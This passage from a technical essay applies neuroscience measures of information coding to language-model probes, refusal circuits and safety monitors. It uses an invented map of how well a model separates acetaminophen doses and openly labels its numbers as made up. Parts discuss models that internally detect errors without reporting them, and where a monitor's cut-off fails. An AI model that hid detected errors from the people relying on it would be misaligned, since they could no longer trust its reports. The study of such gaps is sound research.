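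In a simple version, one code has a slope of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a slope of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Both have I = 1. Extra noise of variance 1 reduces the information to 0.5 in the first code and about 0.01 in the second. A language model's later layers add no such noise, but their weights are fixed. A probe that researchers fit to thousands of prompts may pick out a faint signal that those weights don't.

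### What an animal's choices reveal

Neuroscientists face the same question about brains. They can compare an animal's accuracy with that of an ideal observer who sees the recorded neural activity. *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* explains that the two accuracies should match if the animal is limited mainly by noise in its sensory neurons.

In mice, the neural and behavioural thresholds for tilt seem to be far apart. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once and reported a threshold of 0.35° in V1, almost 100 times smaller than those reported in behavioural studies of mice. They concluded that later readout stages limit the mice's perception. The 15.2° threshold from Kafashan and colleagues came from far fewer neurons and different stimuli.

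To study the readout, researchers also hold the stimulus fixed and measure how a neuron's fluctuations correlate with the animal's estimate of it. This is the neuron's choice correlation. If the animal uses the best linear weights, Yang and colleagues give the prediction

C_k = d′_k / d′,

where d′_k comes from neuron k alone and d′ from the animal's behaviour. More informative neurons should therefore predict choices better. The noise correlations drop out because the covariance between the responses and the readout is Σw, and the best weights w are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′, so only the slopes f′ remain.

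In the earlier example of two neurons with a noise correlation of 0.5, each neuron alone has a d′ of 1 per degree, and the pair has 1.15. The best readout gives each neuron a choice correlation of 0.87. If the animal read only neuron A, A's choice correlation would be 1 and B's would be 0.5, even though B would have no effect on the choice.

Redundancy makes choice correlations harder to interpret. In the earlier example of a one-degree wobble with I₀ = 100, the best readout has a variance of 1.01. A readout that extracts only a tenth of I₀ has a variance of 1.1, so its threshold is only 4% higher. Most of its fluctuations come from the wobble, which the neurons share, so its choice correlations look nearly optimal. Yang and colleagues show that they roughly equal the optimal ones multiplied by a factor, the wobble's share of the readout variance, which is 0.91 here. A factor close to 1 therefore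 suggests that the animal wastes little information, but it doesn't identify which neurons the animal reads.

Choice correlations can also conflict with the results of interventions. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* studies monkeys judging which way they were moving. Neurons in one brain area, VIP, had choice correlations about twice as large as the best readout predicts, while those in another area, MSTd, were close to the prediction. But inactivating VIP didn't significantly affect the monkeys' thresholds, and inactivating MSTd worsened them substantially. Depending on how the two areas share noise, the monkeys could have been giving VIP either too much weight or too little.

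Similarly, a probe's score might predict which requests a language model refuses even if what the probe measures has no effect on the refusals, because the score and the refusals both depend on the wording of the request. Researchers can test this more directly in a model than in a brain, since they can replace any activation and run the same prompt again.

### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

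Each transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each adds a vector to the activation. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) studied these vectors in 18 pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model, trained to predict text, and its instruction-tuned version.

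For each part of each layer, they tested how well a linear probe on its vectors could separate harmful from harmless prompts. They also measured how much adding the vector raised the logits of refusal words relative to compliance words, and how much larger this effect was for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

Probes could already separate the prompts in the base models, and further training didn't systematically improve them. But the MLPs' contribution to refusing harmful prompts rose in all 18 pairs of base and tuned models, and attention's rose in 12. This suggests the additional training mainly strengthened the link between an existing distinction and the output. Weng and colleagues measured base and tuned models at different points in the prompt, but the MLP increase persisted in all six pairs they compared on identical inputs.

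They also found that strong MLP contributions moved to later layers. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of the positive contribution before the additional training and 64% after it. These percentages are less certain than the overall increase, because the method converts intermediate activations directly into logits. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues note in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) that such conversions often give uninterpretable results in early layers.

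Weng and colleagues then intervened on 100 matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts. While a model processed each benign prompt, they replaced some attention vectors with those from the matching harmful prompt. This raised the number of benign prompts that Gemma4-12B refused from 14 to 58. When they also restored the original MLP vectors in selected later layers, the number fell to 16. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding numbers were 11, 39 and 14.

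This is good evidence that attention vectors carry a distinction that later MLPs use, at least in these two models. But in Qwen3.5-9B, refusals stayed at 29 after the attention swap. The selected MLP layers also weren't the only ones that mattered. In three models, restoring randomly chosen later MLPs removed 30% to 84% of the swap's effect on the refusal score, compared with 64% to 87% for the selected ones. Because the prompts were only harmful or benign, the experiment doesn't show whether models use finer differences in severity.

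### Detecting an error without reporting it

Models may also fail to report something a probe can read easily. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multi-step arithmetic problems. In some versions, they replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. A linear probe detected these errors with an AUC above 0.98 in every model, including one that they also ran in reasoning mode.

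Outside reasoning mode, none of the models hedged in any of its 258 answers. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the models gave only two extreme values, and their error rates were about the same at both.

The probe's score didn't predict whether an error would spoil the final answer either, with an AUC of 0.47 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. But Goel and colleagues had trained the probe to detect errors, and every problem in this comparison contained one, so there was little reason to expect its score to vary with the outcome. A probe trained on the outcomes might do better. Outside reasoning mode, the models also solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even when no error was inserted, so there were few correct answers to spoil.

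In a more informative experiment, Goel and colleagues had the models regenerate the step before the one where the probe signalled an error. The share of altered problems in which the probe signalled an error fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't improve. The activity that the probe detected was therefore probably not the main cause of the wrong answers. Goel and colleagues claim only that the errors are decodable.

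### Is a readable variable close to being expressed?

Dimofte and colleagues looked for a connection between what a probe can read and what a model is about to express. They multiplied each activation by the average Jacobian from that layer to the last and converted the result into token probabilities. They defined the "loudness" of a topic such as direction as the logarithm of the summed probabilities of words related to it.

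They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while the models reasoned about moves on a grid. Probes predicted which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer at that point, so chance accuracy was 25%. Linear probes trained at random positions in the reasoning were 75.1% accurate at the loudest positions and 65.5% at random ones in GPT-OSS, and 43.2% and 34.7% in Qwen. The trend persisted after the researchers removed direction words and their neighbours, so the probes weren't just relying on words the model had written.

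This is some evidence that variables are easier to read where the model is closer to expressing them. But loudness differs from output Fisher information, because moving probability from "left" to "right" changes the output a lot without changing the loudness of "direction". The most probable direction word from the converted activations was the right move only 26.6% of the time at GPT-OSS's loudest layer. Dimofte and colleagues make no causal claims. Their test of a second topic, the layout of the grid, was inconclusive because probes could barely decode it.

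### Four combinations

Researchers can measure linear and output Fisher information along the same danger scale and compare where each is high or low. The two measures use different noise, so "high" and "low" in the table are relative to other parts of the scale in the same model.

| Linear | Output | Plausible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The answer depends on a clear internal distinction | Shift the activation to the next danger level and check that the answer changes as it does between real prompts |
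| High | Low | The answer is already nearly certain, or this token doesn't depend on danger | Make the same shift, then examine the logits, later tokens and answers to a question about severity |
| Low | High | The output responds to something that also varies with wording, such as alarm, or danger has a different direction in each topic | Shift from calm to alarmed wording at one danger level, and repeat the danger shift within each topic |
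| Low | Low | The model doesn't make the distinction, or makes it elsewhere | Swap activations between matched prompts at other layers and positions |

High linear information with low output information doesn't prove that the model ignores the variable. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed readable during the reasoning, but strong contributions to refusal appeared only when the answer began. Measuring the output in the middle of the reasoning would have missed those contributions. But a model may fail to use a well-ordered code. This may have happened when Cacioli's models compared durations and distances.

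Low linear information with high output information could be a safety problem. Suppose rewording shifts the activation as much as a change of three danger units would (ε = 9). Linear Fisher information then can't exceed 1/9, but in the yes-or-no example, the output Fisher information at p = 0.5 is 1. The model's answer would be sensitive to danger but even more sensitive to wording. It might refuse a mild request that sounds alarming and comply with a more dangerous one that sounds calm.

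If both are low, similar outputs for the real prompts across a range of questions would suggest that the model doesn't make the distinction. If the outputs differ, swapping activations at other layers and positions can help locate what the measurement missed.

### Keeping interventions realistic

Adding a vector can produce an activation that no real prompt would produce, and the later layers' response may then reveal little about how they normally work. For example, adding a large vector in the danger direction might trigger a refusal even if the model never uses the small differences in that direction between real requests.

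Small steps along naturally occurring differences reduce this problem. A shift of δ = f′Δθ follows the average difference between prompts at neighbouring danger levels. Its size relative to ordinary rewording is

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = Δθ√I,

which is d′. A shift of one discrimination threshold, at d′ = 1, is therefore as large as one standard deviation of the noise along the best readout. A larger shift can also be realistic if it moves activations from one danger level to where activations at the next level normally lie.

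The swaps by Weng and colleagues have a similar advantage, because each inserted vector came from a real prompt. But the combination may still be unnatural, since the rest of the computation comes from a different prompt. One check is to insert a quarter, half and then all of the difference, and compare the effects with those of random shifts of the same d′. If inserting the full difference changes the answer much less than switching between the two prompts does, the model must get most of the distinction from another direction, layer or position.

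## How would one map a model's resolution along a danger scale?

A resolution map would list pairs of neighbouring danger levels and show how well a linear readout of a model's activations distinguishes each pair. The procedure described here is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It varies the dose in Sofroniew and colleagues' message about Tylenol, because a dose has units and researchers can change it without changing the rest of the prompt. The model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Hong used to repeat their experiment.

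### Choosing the scale

The variable is the dose a user claims to have taken: 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 mg. Each dose is double the one before, so using θ = log₂(dose) makes every step 1 unit long. Fisher information then has units of "per squared doubling" and equals d′² for each step. The map should report d′ for named pairs of doses, since d′ doesn't depend on the units.

Hong's doses started at 500 mg, and the step from 500 to 1,000 mg adds a digit. Cacioli found that language models place numbers further apart when the digit count changes, so a high d′ for that step might only reflect how the numbers are written. The four doses used here all have four digits. Researchers should also check that the model's tokenizer splits them all into the same number of tokens.

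Fisher information is defined for a vanishingly small change, but text can only change a dose in finite steps. A small step, such as from 1,000 to 1,010 mg, would have an effect too small to measure well. Suppose a readout separates 1,000 from 2,000 mg with a d′ of 2.23. If the activations change evenly with θ, it separates 1,000 from 1,010 mg with a d′ of about 0.03. The square of that is 0.001, and with 250 prompts per dose the standard error would be roughly 80 times as large. The edit also replaces a round number with an unround one, which may affect the model more than the extra 1% does. It is better to estimate (d′/δθ)² over a whole doubling, just as Kafashan and colleagues estimated it over a 45° difference in direction.

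### Dose is only a proxy for danger

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, gives 4,000 mg in 24 hours as the adult maximum for acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, also called paracetamol. It warns that the risk is greater for people who drink heavily or have liver disease. According to Harvard Health's *Acetaminophen safety*, some people may suffer liver damage even below the limit. Body weight also matters. *Evaluation of cut-off values in acute paracetamol overdose* grouped patients by dose per kilogram. Blood levels of the drug were above a line used to guide treatment in 4% of patients in the lowest group and 67% in the highest.

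Relative to body weight, 8,000 mg for a 100 kg person is the same as 4,000 mg for a 50 kg person. If some prompts mention a small person and others a large one, a model that accounts for weight will respond differently to the same dose, and the estimator will treat the difference as noise. The prompts should therefore describe an adult who took the whole amount at once, and leave out weight, alcohol and illness.

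A low d′ between two doses also isn't a fault if the doses are about equally dangerous. The step from 4,000 to 8,000 mg is a good test because it doubles the daily maximum. Researchers could express the results in units of danger by asking toxicologists to rate the prompts. If a doubling raises the average rating by 3 points, a threshold of half a doubling corresponds to about 1.5 points.

### Writing the prompts and fixing the measurement

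The procedure needs about 1,000 contexts, which are short messages with a gap for the dose. They should vary in the user's complaint, the tone, the sentence structure and the position of the number. Each must make sense at every dose, which rules out "I took my usual {X} mg". Researchers would use 500 contexts to choose which activation directions to keep, and the other 500 to measure information. Filling each context with each of the four doses in turn gives 4,000 prompts, and the model needs to process each only once.

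Slight variants of one message don't count as separate contexts. Cavanagh and colleagues drew the 200 messages for their bank-chatbot experiment from only 147 independent sources. They calculated that treating all 200 as independent made their standard errors too small by a factor of about 1.17.

Researchers should choose the layer and token position before they see any results, because searching every layer for the most striking blurred region would make it easy to mistake a chance fluctuation for a finding. The last token before the reply is a sensible choice because it is the same in every prompt and comes after the whole message. Sofroniew and colleagues measured activations at the colon after "Assistant", and Hong used the last token of the prompt at layer 21 of 32.

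### From 4,096 coordinates to 50 directions

Each activation in this model has 4,096 coordinates. Kanitscheider and colleagues' estimator needs more than (4,096 + 2)/2 = 2,049 contexts per dose for the covariance matrix to have an inverse, and many more to be precise. With 250 contexts per dose, projecting the activations onto 50 directions first is more practical.

In principle, a single direction could be enough for each step, because the best readout weights, w = Σ⁻¹f′, capture all of the linear Fisher information. Finding w exactly would require knowing Σ, which is the original problem. But a set of 50 directions loses little information if some combination of them is close to w.

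Neuroscientists also reduce dimensions when they have too few trials. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* kept the first six principal components, the directions in which activity varied most. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* simulated 500 trials per stimulus and kept five directions from partial least squares, which finds directions in which activity varies together with the stimulus.

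Using principal components to choose which directions to keep is risky, as the mouse recordings showed. Suppose one direction shifts by 1 per doubling and has a noise variance of 4, while another shifts by only 0.1 but has a noise variance of 0.0025. If their noise is independent, the first contributes 1/4 = 0.25 to the Fisher information and the second contributes 0.01/0.0025 = 4. Keeping only the more variable direction would discard 94% of the information. Partial least squares is better suited, but it also tends to favour high-variance directions.

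A reasonable compromise is to use 50 directions. Three are the weights of regularised linear classifiers, one trained for each of the three steps, and partial least squares supplies the other 47. Researchers can then repeat the measurement with 25 and 100 directions. If the measured information keeps rising with the number of directions, the projection is still discarding some. A projection cannot add linear information, so apart from sampling error the result is a lower limit on the linear information in the full activation.

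The directions have to come from separate contexts from those used to measure d′. If the dose had no effect and the 4,096 coordinates had independent noise of variance 1, the measured averages at two doses, with 250 contexts each, would still differ by chance, typically by a distance of √(4,096 × 2/250) = 5.7. Projecting the same data onto the line between the averages would therefore give a d′ of about 5.7 when the true value is zero. The bias correction can't remove this error, because it is valid only for directions fixed in advance. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity* did fit its directions to a whole recording session, but only to draw a plot, and later checked the pattern by cross-validation.

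### Using the same contexts at every dose

The estimator assumes that each dose is measured on a separate sample of contexts. It subtracts 2N/(T dθ²), which is 0.4/dθ² for N = 50 directions and T = 250 contexts, to remove the chance difference between two independent averages. Using the same 250 contexts at both doses would cancel out differences in wording. But if each context shifts the activation in nearly the same way at both doses, the chance difference is much smaller, and the estimator subtracts too much.

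For example, suppose the noise for a given context has a correlation of 0.9 between the two doses. The chance difference then adds only about 0.04, but the formula still subtracts 0.4. A smaller error works in the other direction, because two covariance matrices from the same contexts contain less independent data than the formula assumes. Together, these errors would turn a true value of 0.41 into an estimate of about 0.1, and a true value of zero into about −0.36. An analyst who overlooked them could report a blurred region that does not exist.

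One solution is to split the 500 measurement contexts at random for each pair of doses, using 250 at the lower dose and the other 250 at the higher. Researchers can repeat this with many splits and average the estimates. Each estimate is unbiased under the usual assumptions, and the average is at least as precise as one from a single split.

### Three invented steps

With N = 50, T = 250 and dθ = 1, the bias-corrected estimate is

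Î = raw × 447/498 − 0.4.

A raw value of 6.0 becomes 5.39 − 0.4 = 4.99. Kanitscheider and colleagues also give a formula for the variance of the estimate, which for these settings simplifies to

Var(Î) ≈ (2/445) × (I² + 7.95 I + 1.59).

The true information I is unknown, so the standard errors in the table use the estimate in its place.

| Step | Raw | Corrected, with standard error | d′ | Threshold at 80% correct |
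|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 mg | 6.0 | 4.99 ± 0.55 | 2.23 | about 1.7-fold |
| 2,000 to 4,000 mg | 0.9 | 0.41 ± 0.15 | 0.64 | more than 2-fold |
| 4,000 to 8,000 mg | 0.45 | 0.00 ± 0.09 | about 0 | more than 2-fold |

An observer who sees one activation and has to say which of two doses produced it needs a d′ of 1.68 to be right 80% of the time. In the first step, where d′ is 2.23 per doubling, the doses must differ by 1.68/2.23 = 0.75 doublings, or 1.7-fold. Under Kafashan and colleagues' two-response convention, the threshold is 1.45-fold. The map should state which convention it uses.

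The figure of 1.7 assumes that activations change evenly between 1,000 and 2,000 mg. A sudden change at 1,500 mg would give the same d′ for the whole step, but the threshold would then depend on the starting dose. Prompts at 1,400 mg, about half a doubling above 1,000 mg, would help check this.

For the second step, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2.6 doublings, or more than 6-fold. It would be wrong to report that number, because it assumes that activations keep changing at the same rate up to about 12,000 mg, and the third step suggests that they don't. The data support only the conclusion that the threshold is larger than the step, because d′ for this step is 0.84 even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

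The third estimate is close to zero, and another sample could easily give a negative value. Researchers should report negative estimates as they are, since rounding them up to zero would bias any average. The upper end of the 95% interval is a d′ of about 0.41, or 58% correct. So if the assumptions hold, the best linear readout of these 50 directions would do little better than chance at telling whether someone claimed to have taken 4,000 or 8,000 mg.

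These standard errors assume that the contexts are independent. If the contexts come in families of similar messages, researchers can leave out one family at a time and see how much the estimate changes. They should also train an ordinary classifier and test it on new contexts. For the first step, a d′ of 2.23 predicts 87% accuracy for the best readout, so a well-trained classifier should score slightly lower. A much lower score would suggest a problem with the Gaussian assumption, the bias correction or the classifier.

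### Repeating the measurement at the output

Researchers can test whether the model's answer also changes with the dose by adding "Is this amount dangerous? Answer yes or no" to every prompt. They should repeat the activation measurement on the new prompts, because the question may change what the last token represents.

Because each context appears at both of two neighbouring doses, the difference between its activations at those doses is the shift δ that the dose causes in that message. Researchers can calculate the output Fisher information G at several points along this shift and add up √(δᵀGδ), as Cavanagh and colleagues did for edited messages.

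Running both prompts and comparing the probabilities of "yes" takes less compute and gives the exact change. Fisher information is still useful because it can show where along the shift the answer changes and whether the shift at layer 21 explains the change. If the answers to the real prompts differ much more than the distance along the shift predicts, the dose must affect the answer through something other than that shift. This is quite possible in a transformer, because later layers can still retrieve information from the position of the number.

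### Is the blurred region real?

The invented map suggests that the model does not distinguish 4,000 mg from 8,000 mg. Researchers should try to disprove this before accepting it.

| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use 1,000 contexts per dose | The estimate rises clearly above zero | The first sample was too small |
| Train a nonlinear probe | It separates the doses in new contexts | The information is there, but not in linear form |
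| Measure other layers and positions | d′ is high elsewhere | The model keeps the distinction somewhere else |
| Use held-out wordings, such as forum posts | The doses separate | The blur belonged to the first set of messages |
| Write "eight thousand" instead of "8000" | The doses separate | The model has trouble with the numeral |
| Put the same numbers in harmless messages | 4,000 and 8,000 blur there too | The problem is with numbers, not danger |
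| Ask which of two people is in more danger | The model reliably answers correctly | The measurement missed a distinction that the model uses |

Using 1,000 contexts per dose would reduce the standard error near zero from 0.09 to 0.02. If the estimate stayed at zero, the upper limit on accuracy would fall from 58% to about 54%. Alternatively, one could use the larger sample to measure 200 directions, with a standard error of about 0.04, to test whether the projection had discarded the signal.

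A nonlinear probe that succeeds might only be detecting which digits the prompt contained, since different prompts almost always produce different activations. Researchers can check this by training a probe to tell 4,000 from 8,000 in harmless messages, for example about the weight of a parcel, and then testing it on the medicine messages. If it works there too, the model has kept the number, but this doesn't show that it represents one dose as more dangerous than the other.

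The comparison task has the same weakness. Most of Cacioli's models reliably chose the larger of two numbers, so a model could pick the more dangerous dose by picking the bigger number. Describing the doses as tablets could fix this. Forty tablets of 100 mg make 4,000 mg, and sixteen tablets of 500 mg make 8,000 mg, so the larger number of tablets goes with the smaller dose. Mixing such pairs with others in which the larger dose has more tablets of a lower strength would keep a model from succeeding by comparing only the counts or only the strengths. Each pair should appear in both orders, because models can favour an option for its position.

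A comparison task can also give a behavioural threshold. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) tested an image model that judged which of two charts showed a stronger correlation. For each starting correlation, the researchers fitted a curve to the model's accuracy and defined the threshold as the difference at which the model was right 75% of the time. The same method works for doses. If the model compares two messages as well as the best linear readout would, the invented first step predicts a 75% threshold of about 1.34-fold. A much higher measured threshold would suggest that the model uses the information poorly.

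A model could fail the comparison task even if its activations still distinguish the danger levels. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found that linear probes could recover how strong the evidence for a medical claim was, even though the models' stated grades did not reveal it. The tablet version of the task also requires multiplication, so some failures could be arithmetic errors.

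The claim that a linear readout at layer 21 can't tell these doses apart is narrower than the claim that the model treats 4,000 and 8,000 mg as equally dangerous, and different results would refute each. A high d′ from a larger set of directions at the same layer and position would refute the narrower claim. Reliable success on the tablet comparison, with wordings not used to design the test, would refute the broader one, even if the map looked flat.

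The yes-or-no answers could also refute the broader claim. Suppose the model's probability of answering "yes", averaged over contexts, is 0.60 at 4,000 mg and 0.90 at 8,000 mg. Someone who saw a single answer could guess the dose correctly 65% of the time, which is better than the 58% upper limit for the linear readout. The model would then be using a difference that the map did not show.

### Choosing test cases and a monitor's cut-off

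If the blurred region held up in these tests, developers would know where to look for mistakes. They could write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the dose is 4,000 or 8,000 mg, and check whether the model's advice is more urgent for the higher dose. Pairs at 1,000 and 2,000 mg would be a lower priority, since the activations there separate well.

Cavanagh and colleagues found that replacing function words, such as "my", "to" or "in", changed the model's output more than replacing other words or changing word endings did. In Qwen3-0.6B, the median change, measured as the square root of the symmetric KL divergence, was 0.40 for function words and 0.21 for word endings. They recommend including more function-word variants in test sets. For medicines, this might mean changing "I took" to "he took" or adding "not".

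The map could also show that a planned cut-off for a monitor won't work. Suppose a monitor has to flag 95% of messages that mention 4,000 mg. The cut-off must then be 1.64 standard deviations below the average score for that dose. If one readout achieves the d′ values in the table for both of the first two steps, the average score for 2,000 mg is only 0.64 standard deviations below the average for 4,000 mg. The monitor would also flag 84% of the 2,000 mg messages and 11% of the 1,000 mg messages.

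Moving the cut-off would only exchange false alarms for missed cases. The developers could instead use the monitor to separate 1,000 mg from higher doses, which it does fairly well, and pass everything it flags to a second system that reads the dose from the text. The score would be a poor way to decide which flagged messages a person reviews first, because it barely distinguishes 4,000 from 8,000 mg.

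### Why a map may not transfer

A monitor keeps the same weights when the messages change. Kanitscheider and colleagues give a formula for how much information a readout trained in condition A extracts in condition B:

I_AB = (f′_Bᵀ w_A)² / (w_Aᵀ Σ_B w_A)

For example, suppose that in formal messages the activation shifts by (2, 1) per doubling of the dose, with independent noise variances of 4 and 1. As in the earlier two-neuron example, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 and the information is 2. In slang, the shift is the same but the second variance rises to 4. The old weights then recover only 4²/(4 + 16) = 0.8, while the best new weights recover 4/4 + 1/4 = 1.25. Slang therefore makes the doses harder to distinguish even with the best weights, and keeping the old weights loses more information. A map made only from formal messages would not show either loss.

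Differences between models can be larger. *Silent Alarm* (2026) tested six models by counting how many words from a fixed list of harm-related words appeared among the top 100 words read from the model at the end of each prompt. This count separated dangerous from safe prompts with an AUC of 0.81 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.73 for the largest Qwen model and 0.38 for the smallest. Some of the variation may arise because the word list suits some models better than others, but anyone who reused one model's measurement on another would face the same problem.

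The 50 directions from one model can't be reused in another, because the two models' activation coordinates have no fixed correspondence. Next-token predictions may be more stable across models. Picozzi argues that sufficiently accurate models of the same language should converge on a shared geometry of these predictions. That argument concerns text prediction in general, so it doesn't guarantee that two models will separate the same doses.

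Models with similar dose curves, such as Claude and Llama, may still use their internal directions differently. In Claude, steering with emotion directions associated with preferred activities made the steered activities more attractive (a correlation of 0.85 across emotions). When Hong steered Llama with such directions, the activities became slightly less attractive (−0.96). Developers who switch to a new model should therefore repeat both the activation measurement and the behavioural tests, starting with the steps that determine their monitor's cut-off.
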